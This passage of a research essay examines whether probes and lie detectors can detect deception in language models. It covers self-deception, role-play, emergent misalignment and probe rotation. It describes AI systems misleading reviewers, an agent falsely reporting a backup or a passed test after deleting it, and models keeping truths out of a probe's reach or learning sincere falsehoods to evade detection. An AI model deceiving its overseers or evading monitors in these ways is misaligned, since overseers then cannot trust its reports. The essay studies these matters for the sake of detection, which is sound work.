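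Some later evidence is more favourable to Trivers. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports a study that followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, although overrating their intelligence had no such effect. This suggests that a false belief can be socially useful, but not that the boys had anything to hide or that they would have been less convincing if they had known the truth.

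### Deception with no belief behind it

A model can also mislead people without believing either the truth or the falsehood. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, as when a stick insect's body fools predators whatever the insect does. Their machine example is an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. The generator always "tricks" the second network without deciding to.

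Conditioned deception depends on circumstances. Examples include an opossum that plays dead when it feels threatened and the dog that whines to be let out. Research on animals separates innate responses from learned ones, but Smith and colleagues group them together because models have no obvious counterpart to that distinction. Tactical deception is the top level, where the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe she has a strong hand, and she might not bluff against a different opponent.

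Only tactical deception requires beliefs about the audience. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human approval to grasp a ball. The reviewers watched from one camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The hand had no explicit awareness of the reviewers. A language model could likewise learn that people approve of a certain sentence in a certain situation, whether or not it represents the sentence as false.

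Smith and colleagues expect each of these simpler habits to have its own mechanism inside the model. If so, a detector that worked perfectly on strategic deception could miss conditioned responses altogether, and success on conditioned responses would be weak evidence of how well a detector identifies strategic deception.

### How a better detector can favour false belief

Pinker finds Trivers's theory convincing only where there is an audience to fool. A lie detector becomes such an audience if training penalises the statements it flags. A simple illustration shows what incentive this creates. Suppose that a false statement earns a model $g$ more than the honest answer. There are three possible outcomes:

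1. The model answers honestly. Its payoff is 0.
2. The model lies knowingly. The detector catches the lie with probability $p$, at a cost of $c$, so the expected payoff is $g - pc$.
3. The model comes to believe the falsehood. The detector has no lie to catch, but the false belief causes errors elsewhere that cost $k$, so the payoff is $g - k$.

Let $g = 1$ and $c = 2$.

| Chance of catching a lie ($p$) | Cost of the false belief ($k$) | Honest answer | Knowing lie | Sincere falsehood |
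|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

With no detector, the model does best by lying and keeping its beliefs accurate. With a detector that catches 80% of lies, the expected penalty for lying exceeds the gain, but the model still does better with a sincere falsehood, which yields 0.7, than with honesty. It does better with a sincere falsehood than with a lie when $pc > k$, which here means that the detector catches more than 15% of lies. It does best with honesty only when $pc$ and $k$ are both greater than $g$, as in the last row.

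The incentive depends on how developers use the detector. If they run it only after training, $p$ is 0 during training and the model gains nothing by believing the falsehood. But if they retrain the model every time it fails and release the first version that passes, some of the incentive returns. Checking facts as well as beliefs can also remove the incentive. If reviewers catch 40% of all false statements, whether or not the model believes them, and the penalty is still 2, the sincere falsehood in the third row yields $0.7 - 0.8 = -0.1$, which makes honesty the best outcome.

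### What a false belief costs

Pinker's argument about thermometers explains why $k$ is often high. If you keep dressing too warmly for the temperature your thermometer shows, you could adjust it to read five degrees high, and you would then dress correctly. But on a freezing night, you would also wrongly conclude that your potted plants were safe outside. It's better to change your rule about when to put on a sweater. When several decisions depend on a piece of information, falsifying it to improve one decision makes the others worse.

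So $k$ is high for a fact that many tasks use, such as the capital of Australia, but it may be low for a belief about the model's own motives. A model that falsely believes it recommends a cloud provider on its merits can still write code, translate and answer questions as well as before. Smith and colleagues note that models sometimes deny abilities they show in other contexts, and that nobody knows whether the models are aware of this.

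The effect of a model's false belief about its own work depends on when the model forms it. A model that wrongly believes halfway through a task that its code runs will build on a broken program and probably fail. If it forms the same belief while writing its final report, no remaining work depends on the belief, so $k$ is close to 0. A developer would also particularly want to check claims like these with a lie detector.

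Park and colleagues suggested in 2023 that self-deception might already have begun to emerge in how language models explained their answers. In one experiment they describe, GPT-3.5 read a story in which a Black man asked about prices and a White woman fidgeted with her pockets, and had to say which of them was trying to buy drugs. It chose the man, citing his question about prices. When the researchers swapped the roles, it chose the man again, this time citing his fidgeting, and it never gave race as a reason.

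GPT-3.5 may well have had no representation of the bias that determined its answer, in which case its explanations were not lies. But the experiment gives no sign of a motive. The model could have learned the association from its training text, which would make the bias what Mele calls "cold", meaning that it arises without a desire for the conclusion. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the line between self-deception and ordinary error is hard to draw.

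### What training finds first

The illustration assumes that training compares all the outcomes and picks the best. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens what a model already does. In a simple version, the push toward a behaviour is proportional to how often the model produces it, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Van Leeuwen makes a similar objection to Trivers, whose theory, he says, makes implausible assumptions about which variants natural selection had to choose from.

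Suppose a mostly honest model knowingly lies in 1% of its answers and states a sincere falsehood in 0.01%. In the second row of the table, the sincere falsehood earns more reward, but training pushes the model about seventy times harder toward lying. Lying would spread first, and training might end before the sincere falsehood caught up. In the third row, lying would die out, and the model might stay honest for a long time because it so rarely believed the falsehood.

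How often each behaviour occurs at the start depends on what is easy to learn. A model that knows a fact well can learn to deny it much more easily than to disbelieve it. Smith and colleagues take the related view that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions and not its beliefs. However, fine-tuning on documents that assert a false claim sometimes makes the model believe it, so training can produce sincere falsehoods. This may happen most easily where the model has no firm view to begin with, for instance on whether a safeguard is adequate. The model may then reach different verdicts on different attempts, and rewarding the favourable one strengthens whatever reasoning led to it, without the model ever having to lie.

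Training can also produce outcomes that the table leaves out, and experiments have begun to test which of them the reward favours. A model might keep the truth in a form that the probe doesn't read. If that cut the chance of detection to 5% and lowered performance by 0.1, the reward for lying would be $1 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.8$, slightly more than for the sincere falsehood. The model might instead acquire a conditioned response. Pinker notes that information used in only one decision doesn't need to be represented separately, because a reflex is enough. A model that denied its bias by reflex would receive the full reward of 1 if the detector missed it, since none of its other beliefs would have changed.

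## The view that there is often no settled belief to detect

Davidson thought a self-deceiver still believes the truth, while Mele thought he need not. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, held that in some cases of self-deception there is no fact about exactly what the person believes. He compared such a person to an audio amplifier that has partly melted. Nobody can draw its wiring diagram, because it no longer has the kind of structure that such diagrams describe. If language models are sometimes like this, then "does the model really believe it?" may have no answer, in which case a lie detector can be neither right nor wrong.

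### Two accounts of belief

Most philosophers of mind broadly accept a representational account of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). To believe that snails are hermaphrodites is to have something in your head that represents that claim and that you can use when you reason and act. The second condition is needed because people also represent things they don't believe. *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) gives the example of imagining something false, which, unlike believing it, isn't a mistake. So a probe can find a claim represented in a model's activations without showing that the model believes it.

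Herrmann and Levinstein adapt this account to language models. They look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false. The tag should be accurate, stay logically consistent across related sentences, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model writes. A tag can meet each condition to varying degrees, so even on this account a model may only partly believe something.

On Dennett's account, a system believes a claim if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. We interpret the system by taking the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes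 a field goal is worth three points, whatever is inside his head. But the stance must also predict something we didn't already know. Treating a lectern as if it wanted to remain at the centre of the civilised world correctly predicts that it will stay put, but we could predict that without the stance.

Different things count as evidence of belief under the two accounts. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that beliefs and intentions explain some of what models do with new names more easily than details of the network do, and that on Dennett's kind of account this is direct evidence of belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the opposite possibility, that a model could have the right sort of internal representations but behave too erratically to count as believing anything.

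### One transcript, two verdicts

Suppose an agent that manages a company's files tells a user that last night's backup worked, when it actually failed. Elsewhere in the transcript, the agent refuses to delete any originals, makes a fresh copy before each risky step, and changes the subject when the user offers to test the backup. Researchers examine the agent's activations and find nothing that represents the backup's failure. Instead, each action is a separate habit triggered by a different detail in the logs.

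On Dennett's account, the agent believes that the backup failed, because that belief best predicts what it does, so its reply was a lie. The reply was not a lie on the representational account, because the agent has no such belief.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses a real case of this kind, in which Dennett heard a designer say of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but no part of the program had even roughly that meaning. Cummins suggests that the program might consider its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move is aggressive enough, which is usually the case early in a game. He denies that such a program believes anything about when to move its queen. Even a program with an explicit instruction to move it early would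 only be executing a rule, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Cummins holds that a belief requires a representation that the system can reason from and check against evidence.

The two accounts probably don't often disagree this sharply. Dennett himself thought his test tightly limits what can be inside a versatile system. A thermostat needs only one link to the temperature, but a machine that could detect cold in several ways and respond in several ways would need a much richer internal organisation. Similarly, if the agent protected the files just as well in unfamiliar situations, a few separate habits would be a poor explanation. Researchers should then expect to find some shared information about the failed backup, though perhaps not in a form that a linear probe can read.

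### Belief, desire and action

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's account of belief, desire and action as a triad, in which knowing two often lets us work out the third. If a dog waits until its owner has left the room before taking a sausage, we can infer that it probably expects the owner to stop it, because we know it wants the sausage. In most situations, it is reasonable to guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate.

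With people, an experimenter can supply the desire by paying them. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment rule called the Brier score. A person announces a probability $x$ for some claim and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is $p$, her expected payment is

$$E(x) = p\left[1-(1-x)^2\right] + (1-p)\left(1-x^2\right), \qquad E'(x) = 2(p-x),$$

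so she earns most by announcing $x = p$. The method works only if she wants the money. A language model can't receive the payment, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could.

What models want, if anything, is disputed. Smith and colleagues consider whether models want to reduce training loss, the error that training minimises, but find this too abstract to be a psychological goal, just as animals don't think about maximising their genetic fitness. So a model's belief and desire are both unknown, and several combinations of the two could explain the same action.

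In one of their examples, a user asks Google's Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses and demands a single-letter answer. The user says that the correct answer will help to build a bioweapon and a wrong one will make the project fail. The model answers C, which is wrong.

| What the model might believe | What it might want | What its answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| C is wrong | To mislead the user | A lie meant to deceive |
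| C is wrong | To refuse, but in the required format | A knowing falsehood with no intention to deceive |
| C is right | To answer the question | A sincere falsehood |

Gemma often went on to tell the user that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plan. A model trying to fool the user probably wouldn't say this, so the second row fits best. If Gemma had given only the letter, all three rows would have fit the transcript.

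Asking the question again without the threat may not settle what the model believes, because a model's beliefs depend on context far more than an animal's do. One sign of this is Gemini's apparent belief that it was another company's model. A researcher who changes the prompt to test a belief may instead change the belief, start a role-play or give the model a reason to lie, and it's hard to tell which has happened.

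Actions would help settle what a model believes. If a man says the ice is safe but walks around the pond, we judge his belief by what he did. A chatbot only produces statements, and when two of them conflict, nothing marks one as its real belief. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in agents, such as coding models, whose actions can contradict their reports. The imagined backup agent, for example, looked like a liar because of what it did with the files.

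Some indeterminacy about belief is harmless. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it's on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere flat, but he is sincere on every one of these interpretations, so we don't need to choose between them. Indeterminacy becomes a problem when equally good interpretations differ on whether the speaker believes the statement. For example, a model that says "this safeguard is adequate" might expect the safeguard to stop nine attacks out of ten, and whether it believes what it said could depend on what counts as adequate.

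### Regular behaviour without a common signature

Even if everyone agreed on which statements were lies, the lies might have nothing in common inside the model. For example, the giant table of stored replies can use a hash, which converts each prompt into a scrambled number, as the address of the reply. Two almost identical prompts then get unrelated addresses, so a probe could memorise the addresses of a thousand known lies and still do no better than chance at detecting a new one.

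The total variation distance in the earlier bound is at its maximum of 1 here, because no address holds both a lie and an honest reply. But the only way to use that difference is to list every lie in advance. A monitor that had the right answers could catch the lies by reading the replies, but detection would then depend on those answers.

Nobody could build the full table, because storing every possible output of GPT-3 would take more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chess offers a more realistic case. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that the piece behind it threatens something. A program that searches through possible continuations may play such moves often, because they win material, and an opponent can learn to expect them. But the program only compares the positions that each move leads to. It gives a high score to any move that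 wins a rook, whether or not the move is a discovered attack, so a probe on the scores could detect that a move was good but not what kind of move it was.

*The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, an earlier essay by Lewis Smith, describes a mixed case, the chess program AlphaZero. Researchers can read some of the program's judgements directly from the neural network that evaluates positions, but perhaps not those that come from a deep search.

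A deceptive model could also rely on search. It might draft several replies, predict how much the user will like each, and send the one with the highest predicted rating. When the truth is unwelcome, it will regularly send something false. An observer could predict this by supposing that the model wants to hide bad news. But the model selects false replies for the same reason as true ones, so a deception probe would have no distinct state to find. A truth probe might still work if the model also tracked which drafts were true, but the procedure doesn't require this.

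Smith and colleagues don't think this exact mechanism is very likely in language models, although models that reason in activations instead of words might come closer to it. In 2025 they thought complex deception usually did have a common sign, because models struggled to carry it out without writing down the plan.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

Some early researchers thought they had caught models lying because probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. The models seemed to represent the truth internally but output something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are tiny by current standards. It compared the probabilities each model gave to possible answers with the output of a linear probe on the model's last layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

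| Questions | GPT-2 XL: model | GPT-2 XL: probe | GPT-J: model | GPT-J: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| True and false claims (CREAK) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues then looked at how confident the model and the probe were when they disagreed. Suppose the model assigns 95% probability to the claim that the singer Sting is a police officer. If the probe assigns 97% to the opposite answer, they call the disagreement "deception", though they don't claim that the model intended anything. If the probe assigns it only 53%, they call the disagreement confabulation, because the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is close to evenly split. They call it heterogeneity when the probe does better on some kinds of question and the model on others.

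Confident contradictions were rare on the first two sets of questions and common only on the third, where the probe also made many errors. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. The probe had also learned from labeled examples, while the model had seen none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on questions with correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the true and false claims, but lost by 1.7 on the yes/no questions. That makes hidden knowledge a less convincing explanation of the original gap.

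These models had no evident reason to deceive, and Liu and colleagues used only one prompt template per experiment, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models lie. Heterogeneity is still a problem for anyone who treats the probe's output as the model's real belief. Averaging the probe's output with the model's answers raised GPT-J's accuracy on the science questions from 88.6% to 90.5%. The answers therefore contained correct information that the probe had missed, and neither source is obviously the model's belief.

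### Is a useful regularity enough?

Even if all this is true, an imperfect lie detector could still be useful. Nervousness, for example, gives away some human liars, although a calm person can lie too. A reader of Angelou and Smith's post similarly objected that it set too high a standard, since researchers can already detect some cases in which a model says one thing and believes another. Smith conceded that a supervised probe might not need a theory of how beliefs relate to activations, but replied that someone still has to decide which training examples are lies, which involves attributing beliefs.

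FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that a detector that catches many instances of deception during testing would let developers find failures, change the training and try again, instead of having only one chance to get it right. This practical argument doesn't depend on any theory of belief, but it does depend on the detector's accuracy, especially if developers train against it. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) reports experiments with 65,000 synthetic conversations in which accurate detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models. With poor detectors, more than 80% of responses became deceptive. A pattern that would help an investigator who uses it once may therefore do harm as a training signal.

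Measuring that accuracy requires cases with clear labels, and there are plenty of these. If a tool reports that a test failed, and a coding agent says the test passed and then quietly deletes it, the agent's statement is a lie on every sensible interpretation. But a detector could be very accurate on such cases without anyone knowing how accurate it is on claims about whether a safeguard is adequate. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic deception. They object that nobody can yet check whether they do, and that a developer would need evidence of this before pausing a deployment because of a detector's score.

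The reply therefore supports using a detector to raise alarms more than using it to rule out lies. Even an imperfect detector can be well worth having for raising alarms, because an investigator can follow up a flagged statement by looking for other evidence that the model knew it was false. But the absence of a flag should reassure the developer only if the detector would have caught every important kind of lie.

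## Whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true

A language model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. If the role changes only the model's words, a truth probe should still classify that statement as false. But if the role makes the model represent Aristotle's view of the world as true, the statement is a sincere falsehood, and a lie detector should not flag it. The question also matters for ordinary use, because a chatbot's default assistant is arguably a character too.

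### The author and the character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, partly by simulating them. Suppose a story says that Linda has asked her ex-colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to represent both that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, but the context can still bring out others. A change in who is asking might be enough, and a model trained to hide a goal only from paying customers may have learned a separate character for them.

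On this account, a model's activations can represent both the model's own view of what is true and the view of the character it is playing. The two may differ or agree, just as a novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C may know better or share the mistake. A truth probe could learn to read either view. The usual training examples, such as "Paris is in France", don't settle which one it learns, because the model and its default assistant character agree on them. A probe that had learned to read the character's view would label everything a sincere flat-earther character said as true.

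Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains models' behavior, but they think it gives some reason for optimism about detecting deception. A model should represent the Assistant's deception much as it represents deception by people in its training text, and researchers have plenty of such text to study. This helps only when the character knows it is deceiving someone, so it would not help when a model plays a sincere flat-earther.

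### Fifteen historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the readings of truth probes shift to match the beliefs of the character a model is playing. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main experiments on a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. The characters were ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five generic types, such as an Athenian chronicler.

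For each character, the experiment compared two sets of 120 false statements on similar topics. People of the character's era believed the statements in one set, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and would have rejected those in the other. If a probe's scores for the two sets move apart when the model takes on the character, the difference can't be due to truth, since every statement is false.

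Sturgeon and colleagues changed the models in five ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave facts about the character's life without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- Character training started from a written description of the character's worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description, and then to describe itself in character.
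- Training on bad medical advice produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples also misbehaves in unrelated areas.

According to the persona selection account, training a model on bad medical advice can cause emergent misalignment by making the Assistant more like a malicious person, since someone who gives such advice is more likely than most people to be malicious.

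The roles did take hold. With the system prompt alone, Llama answered every question about its identity in character.

Probe scores from different models are not directly comparable, so Sturgeon and colleagues put them on a common scale. Let $m_F$ and $m_T$ be the average scores that a model's probe gives to ordinary false and true statements. A raw score $s$ then becomes

$$c = \frac{s - m_F}{m_T - m_F},$$

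which is 0 for a typical false statement and 1 for a typical true one. The lift is the average $c$ after training minus the average $c$ before it.

For example, suppose that before training $m_F = -5$ and $m_T = 5$, and that the falsehoods people believed in Darwin's era average −1.2. Their calibrated score is $3.8/10 = 0.38$. After training, $m_F = -4$, $m_T = 4$ and the same falsehoods average −0.56, so their calibrated score is $3.44/8 = 0.43$ and the lift is 0.05. The raw scores are invented, but 0.43 and 0.05 are Llama's actual calibrated score and lift after persona fine-tuning.

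Sturgeon and colleagues also ran two behavioural tests, adapted from research on how deeply models believe claims implanted by training. They wrote a false claim into the model's own turn, then either challenged the claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on it. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Shift in probe score | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
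|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figure for character training is how much more the era's beliefs rose than the matched statements that the era rejected, which is slightly different from what the other two figures measure. It comes from layer 30. On text in chat format, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance at that layer but worked well at layer 56, where the shift from character training was +0.201.

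Persona fine-tuning looks like acting. The model spoke fluently as Darwin but rarely defended his mistakes when challenged, and it often withdrew a claim without leaving the role. It did defend 64.9% of the claims that were accepted in the character's era and are still true today, so it wasn't just giving in to any challenge. The probe scores also predicted which mistakes it would defend. It defended about 27% of the statements that scored one standard deviation above average and about 7% of those that scored one below.

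Character training had a deeper effect. The trained models defended the era's mistakes, and they also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. At layer 56, the probe also gave lower scores to truths the era had rejected.

For a lie detector, the score before training matters as well as the lift. If the lift was 0.05 and the final score 0.43, Llama's probe scored the era's beliefs at 0.38 before any training. A detector that flagged everything below 0.5 would have flagged these statements by a margin of only 0.12, even when no one had asked the model to play a role.

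### What emergent misalignment changes

The lift of +0.28 is the average for two kinds of statement: denials of historical atrocities (+0.29) and praise for the people responsible (+0.27). The lift for ordinary factual falsehoods was only +0.01. Training on medical advice had therefore changed how the model represented statements on very different subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its worldview. When they trained models to play Ada Lovelace with the same recipe and number of examples, Llama's lift was still smaller than under emergent misalignment.

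However, the comparison is imperfect because the historical characters were tested on outdated science and similar mistakes, while the misaligned models were tested on statements about atrocities. Some of these statements, such as one calling Hitler a visionary leader, express a moral judgement, so a higher score might reflect approval more than a change in factual belief. But Holocaust denial is a factual claim, so approval can't explain the whole increase.

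The behavioural results don't settle the question, because the misaligned models often defended false claims even in the categories where the probe had found almost no lift. The results cover 13 categories of statement, including harmless ones. The models seem to have become more likely to defend falsehoods in general, though they defended only 35% of ordinary truths.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to assert false versions of 12 recent events, then used a probe to measure how strongly the model still ranked the true version above the false one. Models that ranked the true version higher tended to be more misaligned on unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. When the training data instead described a coherent world in which the false version was true, the model usually represented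 that version as true more strongly and was less misaligned.

The two results are compatible because they concern different statements. A model may still represent the fact it has learned to misstate, while its representation of other subjects changes. The persona selection account predicts something like this. A character who repeatedly says things it knows to be false is dishonest, and a dishonest character may have other bad traits. In related experiments, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training models on wrong answers to maths, trivia, cooking and sports questions shifted them most toward dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. So a lie detector might still work on the falsehoods a model was trained to tell, but less well on the misbehaviour that followed from them.

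### A truth direction that rotates

A truth probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Training can move statements along that direction, and can also turn the direction itself. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.58 between Llama's truth directions before and after emergent misalignment at layer 56, an angle of about 55 degrees.

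With an angle that large, an old probe is inaccurate on the new model. If a statement moves one unit along the new truth direction, the old probe's score changes by only 0.58. A one-unit movement at right angles to that direction, which is unrelated to truth in the new model, can change the score by up to 0.81. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model.

They then checked whether the fresh probes had created the lift. With the original probe and its original scale, the lift for denials of atrocities was larger, at +0.48 instead of +0.29, so the activations had also moved along the original probe's direction.

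Rotation also occurs in models that aren't misaligned. At layer 56, the average cosine was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training. For the character-trained models, the original probe showed a shift of only +0.04, while the fresh probes showed +0.201. Much of the problem was the scale. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the old direction but recalculated $m_F$ and $m_T$, the shift was +0.39. A developer who fits a lie detector once and keeps using it through later training could therefore get badly misleading scores. Recalibrating it requires statements that the developer is confident the new model still represents as true or false.

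### Gemini, told that it is Qwen

In Smith and colleagues' experiments, some roles seemed to be much more than acting. They gave Google's Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from another company. One version read only "You are a helpful assistant, trained by" followed by the developer's name. Then they told it, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini rarely went back to describing itself as Google's model, and did so only after long interrogation with convincing evidence or in response to contrived prompts like those used to get around a model's safeguards.

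Other roles were easy to end. After prompts from MASK, a collection of scenarios for measuring honesty, the same instruction to stop roleplaying almost always made Gemini 2.5 Pro identify itself correctly. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini described snapping to attention before it gave a false assurance, which suggests that it was writing fiction.

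Smith and colleagues think plausibility may explain the difference. They asked four Google models whether they would be likely to see each system prompt in real use. All four rated the false-identity prompts as far more plausible than the MASK prompts. When asked to guess who had written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or an engineer.

Gemini may only have been following its system prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt this because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, nor did prompts that assigned it an obviously fictional character or a political figure. But a model that was only following its prompt could also produce this pattern. An instruction to stop roleplaying makes sense after "Pretend you are Qwen", but a model following "You are Qwen" might reasonably treat that instruction as not applying to it, because the prompt doesn't mention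 any pretence. The experiment measured only Gemini's answers, so a truth probe on the statement "I was trained by Google" would be useful additional evidence.

### Why some roles might go deeper

If Gemini did come to believe that it was Qwen, its case differs from Llama's Darwin in at least two ways. First, an AI assistant could quite plausibly be Qwen, but it could not be a Victorian naturalist. Second, the claim is about the model itself. A model has many connected reasons to represent the Earth as orbiting the Sun, but little besides its training and system prompt indicates which company made it, so a change in its belief about its maker would affect few of its other beliefs.

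Plausibility seems to matter even among claims about the self, since Gemini dropped the implausible identities. It is less clear whether a model's representations of facts about the world are generally less likely to change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations to Google's Gemma 3 27B as though the model had taken part in them. In one, the model claims to be conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each question, the study supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers and measured how factual a probe rated each.

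By the end of each conversation, the probe rated false answers about the conversation's subject as more factual than true ones. This happened for chakras as well as for consciousness, so the effect isn't limited to facts about the model itself. But it didn't extend to basic science questions, where the probe still ranked the answers correctly. Gemma's own accuracy followed the same pattern. In the chakra conversation, it fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general ones.

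Few people would call the claims about chakras plausible, so plausibility can't be the only factor. Another may be whether the context presents the role as a pretence. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed Gemma's representations. Smith and colleagues found that the word "pretend" made Gemini's false identity easy to drop. Sturgeon and colleagues' system prompt for Darwin told the model never to mention that it was "playing a role", which implied that it was playing one. The chakra conversation contained no such label, and the model gradually took on the role.

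This could explain why Llama still represented most of Darwin's mistaken beliefs as false. In Sturgeon and colleagues' one condition without a label, which gave only facts about a character's life, the model didn't represent the era's beliefs as true either. But with 32 facts, Llama identified itself as the character only about half the time, so this was a weaker test. A better test would put a plausible falsehood about the world in the system prompt, with no mention of a role, and check whether a truth probe classifies it as true.

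Even when a model's representations flip, it may be wrong to call the result a belief. Lampinen and colleagues also replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, and the probe's ratings switched back and forth as the model took each side in turn. A person who changed their mind with every line of a script would not seem to believe either position. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the changes as role-play. The distinction makes little difference for a lie detector, because the probe would rate the falsehood as true in either case.

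### Truth, or what the character would say?

In all of these results, the probe may be tracking how well a statement fits its context rather than whether the model takes it to be true. For example, a remark about the aether is more likely and more coherent in a conversation with Darwin. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that preceding sentences often changed the output of truth probes even when those sentences had no bearing on whether the statement was true.

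It can be hard to tell whether an instruction to lie changes what a model represents as true or only what it says. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to assess statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10%, yet probes could predict its answer from the middle layers. Long and colleagues conclude that the model kept the facts and reversed its answer later. But the probes were predicting the answer the model was about to give, so they might have detected the planned answer, "False", without detecting any separate record that the statement was true.

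In partial reply, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate the statements people in an era believed from those they rejected, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, so the truth probe wasn't simply measuring what a character would endorse.

Their control experiments are less reassuring, because much of the effect on Llama may have come from a generally historical or biographical context. When they gave 32 facts about a character's life to Llama, the probe's scores for the era's beliefs held up better than its scores for the matched falsehoods, by 0.88 on the probe's raw scale. Facts about the other characters' lives produced a difference of 0.67, about three quarters as large, but had no such effect on Qwen. The Llama figures also come from layer 30, where the probe had trouble with chat text.

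If role-play makes a falsehood more likely as text, and the probe partly tracks likelihood, then the small rise in probe scores after persona fine-tuning overstates any change in belief, which would strengthen the case that the model was only acting. The same objection would weaken the evidence on emergent misalignment, because a misaligned model is also more likely to produce denials of atrocities, and that alone might raise the denials' scores.

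Von Klinski and colleagues raise a different concern about the historical experiments. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message, so the probe measured how the model represented someone else's claim, which the model might never have made itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements into the model's own turn didn't significantly change their results, but the model still hadn't generated them.

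Von Klinski and colleagues instead collected 8,916 answers that three open models generated themselves, either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly. They counted a character's false answers as lies because they contradict what the default assistant believes. This definition of lying is looser than the one used here.

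At first, every false answer appeared under a character's system prompt and every true answer under the assistant's, so a probe could tell them apart by the prompt alone. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed the assistant's true answers under the character's prompt. A probe then had to classify "the Earth is round" as true even when it came from a staunch flat-earther. In that context, the true answer is less likely than the false one and contradicts both the character's beliefs and the instruction to play the part. Many of the eight earlier probes failed this test.

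Von Klinski and colleagues' probe separated the true answers from the false ones better than any other. So at least for well-known facts and openly assigned roles, these models still represented the truth while playing a character who denied it, and the earlier probes had failed to detect it.

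## Whether training can make a falsehood register as true

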